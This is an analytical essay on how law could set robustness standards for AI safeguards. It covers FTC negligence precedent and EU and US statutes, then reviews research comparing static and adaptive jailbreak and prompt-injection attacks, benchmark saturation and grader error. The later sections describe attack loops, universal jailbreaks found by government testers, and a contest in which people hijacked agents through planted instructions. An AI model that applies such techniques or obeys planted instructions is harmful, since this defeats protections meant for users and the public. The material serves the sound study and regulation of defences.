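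Hackers broke into the systems of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. When the FTC sued, Wyndham objected that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected the objection. The judges held that a company is entitled to know that a court could find its conduct unfair, but has no right to a rule that removes every close call. The FTC had alleged that Wyndham used no firewall at critical points and left default passwords in place. After the second break-in, Wyndham had good reason to expect that a court could find its security inadequate.

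The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it never ruled on whether Wyndham's security was unfair. But its reasoning would cover the most careless AI developers. DeepSeek's release of V4-Pro with its predecessor's published weakness looks like a similar failure to fix a known problem. The reasoning helps much less with a developer that trained its model to refuse and filtered its inputs and outputs, but whose safeguards were still defeated by an expert who spent a week on the attack. Whether those safeguards were reasonable is a close call, and the Third Circuit left such cases unresolved.

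### The objection from vagueness

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, did persuade a court that a requirement was too vague. A file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer, installed against company policy, had exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, cancelled the order. Judge Tjoflat (2018) objected in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* that the order held the company to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

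Tjoflat imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce the order. The agency claims that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert testifies that it does. The order gives the judge no basis for choosing between them, yet breaking it could cost LabMD up to $41,484 a day. If the judge sides with the FTC and x isn't enough, the agency can come back and ask for y, and then for z, until the judge is running the company's security department.

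A similar hearing could be held about an AI model, under a law whose only standard is the word "reasonable". One expert might say that a reasonable developer would have scanned whole conversations for harmful requests split into steps, while another might say that scanning single messages was normal at the time.

Tjoflat assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, and cancelled the order only because it didn't say what the company had to do. He suggested that a specific order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been enforceable. A legislature could therefore still judge developers' past conduct by what was reasonable, as negligence law does. But a regulator that wants to order a developer to improve its safeguards would have to specify the improvements, which would make the order much more like a fixed rule.

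Lawyers disagree about how much damage the ruling did. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog (2018), two American law professors, call it "far from crippling". *Policing Cyberspace*, a Boston College law comment, argues that the ruling adds confusion and meaningfully constrains the FTC. Boshell argues in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* that it also puts the agency's existing orders in doubt, because they too rely on evolving industry standards. The FTC adapted, announcing in January 2020 that its new orders were more specific.

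### How to make a vague standard more predictable

Published guidance is one remedy. In 2007, before the first Wyndham break-in, the FTC issued a guidebook for businesses that recommended firewalls and strong passwords. Solove and Hartzog add that the agency bases its idea of good security on widely used standards such as ISO 27001, so a company that reads them can see roughly what the agency expects. They also think checklists make worse law, because new developments can make a specific measure obsolete almost as soon as someone writes it down.

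AI developers have less guidance. The AI Security Institute's *Principles* explain how to evaluate safeguards but don't specify how long a safeguard should hold out against a skilled attacker. Guidance about process helps a developer show that it was careful, but does little to settle whether its model was robust enough.

Accumulated decisions can also give a general word a more definite meaning. By 2017 the FTC had brought more than sixty data-security actions, which the digital rights group CDT (2017) believed had established a baseline. The Third Circuit compared the complaint against Wyndham with an earlier one against a payment processor, CardSystems, and found that every allegation in the earlier complaint closely matched one in the Wyndham complaint. But companies settled most of these cases, so the record mostly shows what the FTC believed and rarely what a judge would have decided.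 The Third Circuit also doubted that companies in 2008 would have thought to read the FTC's complaints.

The timescale is a bigger problem for AI. The FTC took more than a decade to bring its sixty actions, and passwords and firewalls changed little in that time. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 and its successor two weeks apart. By the time a court ruled on one model's safeguards, the model and the attacks on it would be several generations old. Court decisions could still establish lasting principles, such as a duty to test a new model against the jailbreaks that worked on the old one.

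Hindsight calls for a different remedy. A court can ask what the developer knew or should have known on the day it released the model, and ignore techniques that nobody had discovered by then. This is harder than it sounds, but *The Tj Hooper* shows what kind of evidence helps. Four other tows had taken shelter before the storm broke, after their masters heard forecasts like the ones the two tugs missed. Hand valued their decision as expert opinion "formed in the very circumstances", because the masters acted before anyone knew how bad the weather would get.

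The equivalent for a jailbreak would be dated records, such as the developer's own test reports, warnings from outside researchers, and the safeguards that competitors were running on the release date. Such records protect careful developers and expose careless ones. They can't settle everything, though, because the developer keeps selling the model after release. A court would have to judge the release by what was known then, and each later month by what the developer had learned by then.

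### What AI laws require in late 2026

None of the main AI laws in Europe, California or New York sets a pass mark for jailbreaks or prompt injection. Some set a general standard of adequacy, and others require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

| Law or code | Operative words | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
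| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | 2 August 2025 |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| EU ban on certain image generators | "reasonable and adequate" safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers "industry-consensus best practices" | 1 January 2026 |
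| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework | 1 January 2027 |

Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control the safety of machinery. In the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, systems should be resilient to errors and faults, and measures against deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's outputs. A job candidate who hides instructions in a CV fits that description, but a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot fits it less well because the customer has permission to use the system. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 and hope to inform the people drafting technical standards.

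Those standards were supposed to turn "appropriate" into something a company could check. The article also tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, which reproduces the current text. So the EU chose a general standard and planned to add fixed measurements later, but those measurements are late. High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. Companies evidently found it difficult to prepare for "appropriate" without the details, which supports the case for fixed tests. But the delay is also a problem for fixed tests, because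 the people writing the details couldn't finish them on time.

Article 55 matters more for chatbots. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, to carry out adversarial testing and reduce the risks they find. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the chapter containing Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. The article combines both approaches, because "standardised protocols" suggests a fixed test but "reflecting the state of the art" requires the test to be kept up to date.

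Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. It lists jailbreaking among the adversarial pressures that safeguards must withstand. Under the code, evaluators should match the skill that people misusing a model could realistically have. The companies behind Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok have all signed its safety chapter. Their models' results on FAR.AI's test differed widely, but "sufficiently robust" sets no numerical threshold that a regulator could use to judge whether the weaker ones broke the commitment.

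The EU's newest rule on safeguards is its most detailed. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban extends to general image generators if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the EU regulation's explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must account for foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", and the provider must respond when it observes or learns of a way around them.

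This is a reasonable-expectation standard for jailbreaks that is already in force. It also shows how drafters can narrow such a standard without writing a fixed test. "Reproducible" appears to exclude a result that nobody can repeat. The wording on technical modification focuses the standard on people who trick the system through ordinary use and leaves out those who rebuild it. Much of this detail is in the regulation's introductory recitals, which guide courts but don't bind them as the articles do, and no court has yet had time to apply it.

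American states have mostly avoided saying how robust a model must be. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, apply mitigations and take account of industry best practice. They must then follow it or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. How much testing against expert attackers a developer must do therefore depends on what it has promised. The FTC's data-security work started in a similar way. According to CDT, the agency's early actions relied on companies' misleading privacy policies and other public promises, and it argued only later that poor security was unlawful whatever a company had promised.

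New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed to replace the ban with disclosure duties close to California's. A developer in either state can still face an ordinary negligence claim, and the court would have to decide what was reasonable without help from the statute.

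### Whose attackers, and whose safeguards

"What attackers can do at the time" doesn't specify which attackers. A teenager, a criminal group and a foreign intelligence service have very different abilities at any given time. The law could hardly require a company to hold off the intelligence service with a chatbot's safeguards alone, and resisting the teenager is too easy a test for anything important. A drafter could choose the attacker according to the harm, for example by assuming a trained biologist for requests about pathogens and an ordinary user for requests for insults.

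A court that calls an attack foreseeable also assumes a budget for the attacker, even if it names no figure. If the law assumed $1,000, FAR.AI's cost estimates would separate Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain except biology. If it assumed $100,000, the estimates would be no use to a court in judging Claude or GPT, because FAR.AI's search stopped far short of that amount.

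The remaining choice is whether the typical developer or the best one sets the expectation. If the typical developer sets it, a careless industry can excuse itself, which Hand refused to allow. But if the best one does, a single company's breakthrough immediately puts all its competitors in breach, including those that can't afford to copy it. German law has long distinguished three levels. The "generally accepted rules of technology" follow what most practitioners do, the "state of the art" follows the most advanced methods already proven in practice, and the "state of science and technology" requires whatever the latest research shows to be necessary.

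The middle level is close to the result in *The Tj Hooper*, where a few tug owners had shown that radios worked and the others had no good reason to wait. The EU code of practice also leans towards the standard set by leading developers, since its glossary places the "state of the art" beyond accepted "best practice". Neither source gives the number of months a developer has to catch up after a competitor's new safeguard has been shown to work. Because new models arrive every few weeks, the length of that period could affect the outcome of more cases than the choice of level.

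## Whether passing a fixed test predicts resistance to attackers who adapt

Static attacks take far fewer resources to run than adaptive ones, so a regulator would like to test with static attacks alone. That would be enough if models that resist static attacks also resisted adaptive ones. If they don't, a developer could release a model that passes the test but that a skilled attacker can break within hours.

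A static test can rank two models correctly but greatly overstate their resistance to adaptive attacks. Suppose static attacks succeed on 1% of harmful requests against model A and 10% against model B, while adaptive attacks succeed on 60% and 90%. The static test correctly shows that A is stronger, which is all a buyer needs to choose between them. But a court deciding whether A's developer deserves protection from liability needs to know that adaptive attacks succeed against A on 60% of harmful requests.

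### Twelve defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence against static tests. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. For most of them, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

In every attack, the attacker repeats a loop of proposing inputs, scoring how close each one comes to working, and using the most promising to write the next batch. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose how to change the inputs. Reinforcement learning attacks train a model to attack by rewarding it for progress. Search attacks have a language model rewrite the best attempts over many generations. People can also follow the loop by hand. The team chose the methods that seemed most likely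 to work on each defence.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions that remind the model of its task or its safety rules | 95% or more for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, up to 98% for RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ |
| Filters | A separate model screens inputs or outputs | 90% or more for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
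| Secret checks | Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON when the attacker knew its design |

Spotlighting marks off part of the text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The static attack's success rate was as low as 1% with these defences, but that figure comes from running Spotlighting on a model already trained against prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack worked in 28% of scenarios with Spotlighting, 21% with Prompt Sandwiching and 30% with no defence. The static results were therefore already a reason to doubt both defences on that model.

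The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants tried to plant instructions that would hijack an AI agent, and could watch how the agent responded. In each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The contestants had an advantage, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

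A defence that somebody eventually broke may still have stopped most attempts. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of contestants' submissions succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4% with it. But in the task used to test Spotlighting, another defence, submissions succeeded more often with it than without it on four of the six models.

### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence at all, so they allowed a large amount of computation. They also gave some attackers help that a criminal might lack, such as the filters' confidence scores or the section of a paper that explained how the defence worked. However, the search often needed far fewer than the 800 queries it was allowed per scenario. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, half of the successful searches needed 14 or fewer.

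The team tested the defences one at a time, whereas commercial developers combine several. They report that the attacks also got past combinations of filters, but give no figures. They also warn against comparing the 12 success rates, because they mostly followed each defence's original test and those tests differ. Beating Data Sentinel, for example, meant getting the model to do a different harmless task, such as sorting spam, which is very different from getting help with a weapon.

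The static tests in the comparison were also weak. For the defences tested on AI agents, the static figures come from a single standard attack, while FAR.AI's test uses 1,500. So the paper is strong evidence that a small static test can give false reassurance, but weaker evidence that a large one can.

Researchers had already learned this lesson with image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly, and researchers proposed many defences. Athalye and others in 2018, and Tramèr and others in 2020, showed that variants of simple, known attacks broke defences published at leading conferences. Training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks against the model throughout its training did help, but only against the type of attack used.

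The precedent makes the new results less surprising, but language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Simple programs could attack image classifiers better than any person, so researchers could easily run strong adaptive attacks. Skilled people still find attacks on language models that programs miss.

Later studies of AI agents mostly agree. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done best on a static benchmark. However, the adaptive tests used only cases already known to be vulnerable. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an exception. Against a defence enforced outside the model, an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, no better than the standard attack's 4.2%.

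### Whether static tests get the order right

FAR.AI's results offer some support for rankings based on static tests. Its random attacks succeeded far less often than its expert's attacks, but the weak spots ranked in nearly the same order under both, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical order). Perhaps a static test could similarly predict how weak spots would rank under adaptive attacks.

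The correlation can't show that passing a fixed test predicts resistance to attackers who adapt, because the expert's attacks were static too. Timm and colleagues note that static attacks "tend to plateau" on the most robust models.

The correlation also covers only Grok and Gemini, because too few attacks on Claude and GPT succeeded to include them. A regulator would most need the missing data, since developers with strong safeguards are the most likely to pass a fixed test and ask for legal protection. Even for Grok and Gemini, the correlation mostly reflects agreement between the two methods about which domains are weak within each model, not about how developers rank.

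*The Attacker Moves Second* allows a more direct check, because its appendix gives static and adaptive results for the same systems. It tests four models on the same agent tasks, each with no defence and with seven different defences. Across these eight set-ups, the rank correlation between static and adaptive attack success is 0.83 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.39 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.32 on MetaSecAlign. With eight set-ups per model, the two lower figures could easily be due to chance.

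On the fourth model, GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, even with no defence, so it couldn't rank the eight set-ups. The adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios across the same set-ups. *AutoDojo* (2026) found a similar problem on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the static attack worked only 0.3% of the time with no defence. A static test stops being useful for ranking once the model resists nearly all of its attacks, even if adaptive attacks still succeed.

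The static attack did better at ranking the four undefended models. It succeeded in 0% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini, 5% on MetaSecAlign, 30% on Gemini and 35% on Llama, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75%, 96%, 100% and 100%, respectively. The order is the same, except that Gemini and Llama tie under the adaptive search. But the 5% would have badly understated MetaSecAlign's vulnerability to an attacker who kept trying.

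### The same comparison on frontier models

The contrast persists with newer models and a larger set of static attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

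Six static attack techniques succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, in nearly 47,000 attempts on each model. Even if every success involved a different request, the static attacks worked on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus and 0.2% for Fable. An adaptive search, in which an attacking model revised its prompts after seeing the replies, worked on 8.5% for Opus and 5.0% for Fable.

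Fable 5 resisted both kinds of attack better than Opus 4.8, but its lead was smaller against the adaptive search. The static attacks succeeded almost five times as often on Opus as on Fable, and the adaptive search less than twice as often. Most of Fable's remaining lead came from returning empty responses more often. When Franco counted only attempts that got an answer, the adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus and 9.7% on Fable. This suggests that Fable was about as easy to manipulate as Opus when it answered, though an empty response does protect the public.

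Which model resisted better also depended on the topic. Fewer static attacks succeeded on Fable than on Opus in all ten categories of harm, but the adaptive search broke slightly more requests on Fable in three of them, including political misinformation. In cybersecurity, the adaptive search broke far more requests on Opus (11.4%) than on Fable (0.6%). FAR.AI's test had found no universal jailbreaks in either model. The two results can be consistent, because FAR.AI counts only techniques that work on most requests in a domain. But a regulator who concluded from FAR.AI's test that the models were equally resistant would have missed the large difference in cybersecurity.

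Franco's tests didn't include the filters and monitoring that a company may add to a finished product, so the figures don't cover everything a user would face. The attacks also covered many topics less dangerous than weapons, so we can't tell from them how either model would do on FAR.AI's requests.

### How much comes from simply trying again

An adaptive attacker can make more attempts than a static test and can learn from each reply. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tried to separate these two effects. They gave an attacking model up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests, against two small open models with different defences. The self-reminder defence restates the model's safety duties after the user's message. The layered defence combines a similar reminder with Spotlighting,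 then has the model check its own answer before releasing it. The table shows the share of requests on which an attack worked.

| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

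On Qwen, the defenses ranked in the same order in both tests. On Llama, Spotlighting did marginally better than the self-reminder in the static test, but the adaptive attacker beat Spotlighting almost twice as often as the self-reminder. The static difference was only one percentage point, well within the range of chance, so it's fairer to call the static result a tie than a wrong ranking. A developer relying on that result would still have had an even chance of picking the much weaker defense.

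The researchers then repeated the attack on 100 of the Qwen requests but hid the model's replies, so the attacker knew only that each attempt had failed. Under the layered defence, it broke 41 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the static test. Without a defence, it broke 70, compared with 72 when it could read the replies and 33 in the static test. Most of the gain over the static test therefore came from making more attempts, at least for this fairly weak attacker limited to ten attempts.

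This suggests an easy way to improve fixed tests, which is to try many different attacks on each request and count the model as failing if any of them works. The results would then reflect some of the danger from a persistent attacker.

A regulator can't get the same result by adjusting the static score. If every attempt on Llama had an independent 8.0% chance of beating the self-reminder, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on about 57% of requests, but the true figure was 16.3%. The same calculation for Spotlighting gives 52%, compared with a true figure of 31.3%. No single correction works for both defences, because some requests are much harder to break than others and defences differ in how much repeated attempts weaken them.

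### Layered safeguards in production

Qwen and Llama are far smaller than companies' flagship models, and their defences were much simpler. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fuller set of defences. GPT-5.6 Sol is trained to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers read its internal activity and can pause an answer, and a second model reviews flagged conversations and blocks dangerous responses. OpenAI can also restrict or ban suspicious accounts.

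The AI Security Institute tested these safeguards over several rounds before launch, and OpenAI improved them after each one. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks and appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. Days after the launch, FAR.AI ran its static test on the same model and found no universal jailbreaks.

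The two results don't measure the gap exactly. The institute's testers could see the exact policy, the reviewing model's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they happened, which an ordinary attacker could not. OpenAI had also worked to block the jailbreaks those testers reported before FAR.AI began. But the institute expected further testing to find similar ones, so FAR.AI's result of zero is poor evidence that a skilled team would fail.

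The previous model, GPT-5.5, followed the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. FAR.AI later found no such jailbreak. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, and a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

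Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports similar failures in the company's own safeguards. American and British government testers found universal jailbreaks tailored to its particular defences, and built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. This matters for any test with a cut-off, because an adaptive attacker could start from an attack that narrowly missed the cut-off and improve it.

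So the gap persists in layered production systems, but testers report it differently. For the small models, they report a higher percentage of broken requests. For the best-defended products, they usually report that they found a universal jailbreak and how long it took. Those times have risen, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference, for some types of request, in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. A static test would miss an improvement of that size if both models scored zero.

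### Fixing the attacker instead of the attacks

A fixed test doesn't have to use static attacks. A regulator could specify an attacking program and a budget, and let the program adapt to each model:

> Before release, the developer runs version 1.0 of the attacking program, which makes up to ten attempts at each of 360 harmful requests. The model passes if the program succeeds on fewer than 5% of the requests.

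This would still be a rule in Kaplow's sense, and it needn't require much computing. Bayoumi and colleagues spent about four minutes per request and ran their main attacks on an ordinary gaming graphics card. When they repeated the Qwen attack with a different random seed, the totals didn't change, but about a quarter of the individual requests had a different outcome. A pass mark based on the total would therefore be reasonably stable, while a rule that no single request may fail would depend partly on luck.

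Saving the successful attacks and reusing them on other models would lose most of the benefit, because saved attacks no longer adapt to the model being tested. Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when tried once on Llama with the same defence.

In OpenAI's own testing, an automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, a common AI chip. Early on, the best attack it found let the attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack completed none. This result shows that the stronger safeguards worked against that attack, but it is weak evidence of what a new search would find. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI both retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks.

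A standard attacking program would still be weaker than the best human attackers, as the contest showed, and developers would learn to defend against its particular methods. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own automated attacks as a target. They consider surviving such an attack necessary but not sufficient for a robust defence.

The program would also need updating as better attacking models appeared, which would make results harder to compare over time. When Franco tested Claude Fable 5.1, the adaptive search succeeded on 8.8% of requests, up from 5.0% on Fable 5, but it used a newer attacking model. Some of the increase may have come from the stronger attacker, and Franco didn't rerun the test on Fable 5 to find out how much. A regulator who changed the attacker would have to retest some older models with the new one before concluding that safeguards had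 got worse.

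## How long a fixed test stays informative

A regulator who never changes a test can compare this year's models with last year's. But the results become less informative as scores bunch near the maximum, test questions leak into training data, and developers block the attacks in the test without blocking similar ones. Automated graders also make mistakes, which distort the results more as real failures become rarer.

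### Scores near the ceiling

A test is saturated when most systems score so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard is an example. Ten full-time testers wrote 1,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and three specialists had to agree before an answer counted as highly harmful. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 8 such answers, Llama 3.1 405B gave 10 and Claude 3 Opus gave 13, with margins of error of 8 or 9 either way. GPT-4o, with 67, was measurably worse than all three, but the differences among those three were too small to rank them. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025.

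Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for the same pattern in 60 language-model tests, most of which measure ability rather than safety. Their index rises towards 1 as the gap between the best and fifth-best models shrinks relative to the margin of error:

> saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

On this index, 29 of the 60 tests had high or very high saturation, but that count depends on a debatable adjustment for test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, the formula treats a test with 1,000 items as if it had about 32. Scale AI's leaderboard scores 0.92 with this adjustment, but only 0.07 if all 1,000 prompts count. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full size, the tests kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category.

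Saturation is sometimes acceptable. If every model passes because every model has become robust, the test has served its purpose, and it can still be used as a minimum standard.

### Telling 1% from 2%

Suppose a test has 200 harmful requests, and model A fails on two of them while model B fails on four. B's failure rate is twice A's, but two equally robust models would split six failures at least this unevenly about two times in three by chance. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1% to 3.6% for A and 0.5% to 5.0% for B, overlap heavily.

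A pass mark would have the same problem. If a model passes with at most two failures, and the true failure rates are 1% for A and 2% for B, A would fail the test about 32% of the time and B would pass about 24% of the time. If B's developer could run the test three times with independent results, B would have a 55% chance of passing at least once.

The number of requests needed to tell two models apart is roughly:

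> 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates. The factor 7.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80% and the chance of finding one when none exists at 5%.

| True failure rates | Requests needed for each model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

A 200-item test that worked well when models failed 10% or 20% of the time is therefore far too small once they fail 1% or 2% of the time. Giving both models the same requests can help. In the best case, where every request that succeeds against A also succeeds against B, about 800 requests would be enough.

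The best-known public suites all have fewer than 2,300 cases. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, HarmBench has 400 and StrongREJECT has 313. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection, pairs ordinary tasks with planted instructions in 949 combinations. Many of these reuse the same task, so they provide less information than 949 independent cases would. Researchers often use only part of a suite, and Beyer and colleagues cite a study that used 40 requests.

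### Leaked questions

The clearest measurements of leakage come from tests of general knowledge and ability. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that over 16% of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, was significantly contaminated for Meta's Llama 2. It also warns that restricting access to a test may not prevent leakage, because a new model can learn the contents by training on another model's answers.

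Leakage affects jailbreak tests differently, because the right response to every harmful request is to refuse, so there is no answer key to memorise. A model that came across the requests on a web page wouldn't gain much, but one trained to refuse those exact requests would. This needn't involve cheating, since a published list of harmful requests is an obvious source of training examples. Scale AI acknowledged that its testers had practised on models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, so those models' developers might already have trained on similar attacks. The MMLU figure doesn't show how much such training raises jailbreak scores.

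### Defences that fit the listed attacks

In AgentDojo, the planted instruction normally asks for something unrelated to the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared these "fixed-target" attacks with "near-target" ones, which push the agent towards a wrong or harmful result close to the task it was given. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded.

| Model | Fixed target | Near target, incorrect result | Near target, harmful result |
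|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 13.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The fixed-target percentages seem to reflect zero to three successes in roughly 135 cases per model, too few to rank the models. The differences were much larger for the near-target attacks, which, with three attempts, produced incorrect results in 32.4% of cases on GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.5% on Claude Opus 5.

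Training a model against AgentDojo's published attacks would produce results like these. But near-target instructions may be harder to spot because they resemble what the user wanted, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Most of the extra failures were incorrect results rather than harmful ones. Under either explanation, a near-zero score on the listed attacks is weak evidence that a model resists slightly different ones.

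The contrast can be far greater for jailbreaks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the requests used one short, reusable technique. A fixed test of direct requests would have given this model an excellent score.

### Mistakes by the grader

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used the graders from five safety tests to score answers to the prompts from all five. They generated each answer once and reused it, so any difference in scores on the same prompts came from the graders. On the prompts from one test, ForbiddenQuestions, the test's own grader marked 97% of answers unsafe, while StrongREJECT's grader marked about 45% unsafe and JailbreakBench's marked 12%.

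Some of this spread reflects different standards rather than error. JailbreakBench's grader checks for specific harmful details, while the ForbiddenQuestions grader flags almost any answer. The 13 models were also small and open, and three had been altered to weaken their refusals, so the spread might be different for frontier models. But a legal limit of, say, 20% unsafe answers would be meaningless unless the law also named the grader. The choice of grader also affected the models' rankings. Even without the ForbiddenQuestions grader, one model tuned for finance ranged across nine of the 13 places depending on the combination of prompts and grader.

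Grader errors matter more when failures are rare. Suppose graders with FAR.AI's error rates (2.3% false alarms and 23.6% misses) judged a model that fails on 10 of 1,000 requests. They would catch about eight of the failures and wrongly flag about 23 safe answers, so the model's measured failure rate would be about 3% instead of 1%. A model with a true rate of 2% would score 3.8%. Telling these two models apart would take more than 9,000 requests instead of 2,300.

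A score can also mislead even when the grader is right about what happened. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), planted instructions never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo under the default prompt. But the agent often held back from financial actions when the user hadn't given enough detail. Some of its apparent resistance was ordinary caution, which could disappear in a product that tells the agent to act without asking.

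### Where the public suites stand

AgentDojo's standard attack used to work much more often. VentureBeat cites a 17.6% success rate with no defence in tests of Meta's LlamaFirewall. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 tests, the rate was 30% or more on undefended Gemini and Llama models. By October 2026, fixed-target attacks succeeded 0% to 2.2% of the time on the models in *On Task, Off Track*. These studies used different models and set-ups, so the size of the decline is approximate, but AgentDojo's original attacks no longer distinguish between leading models.

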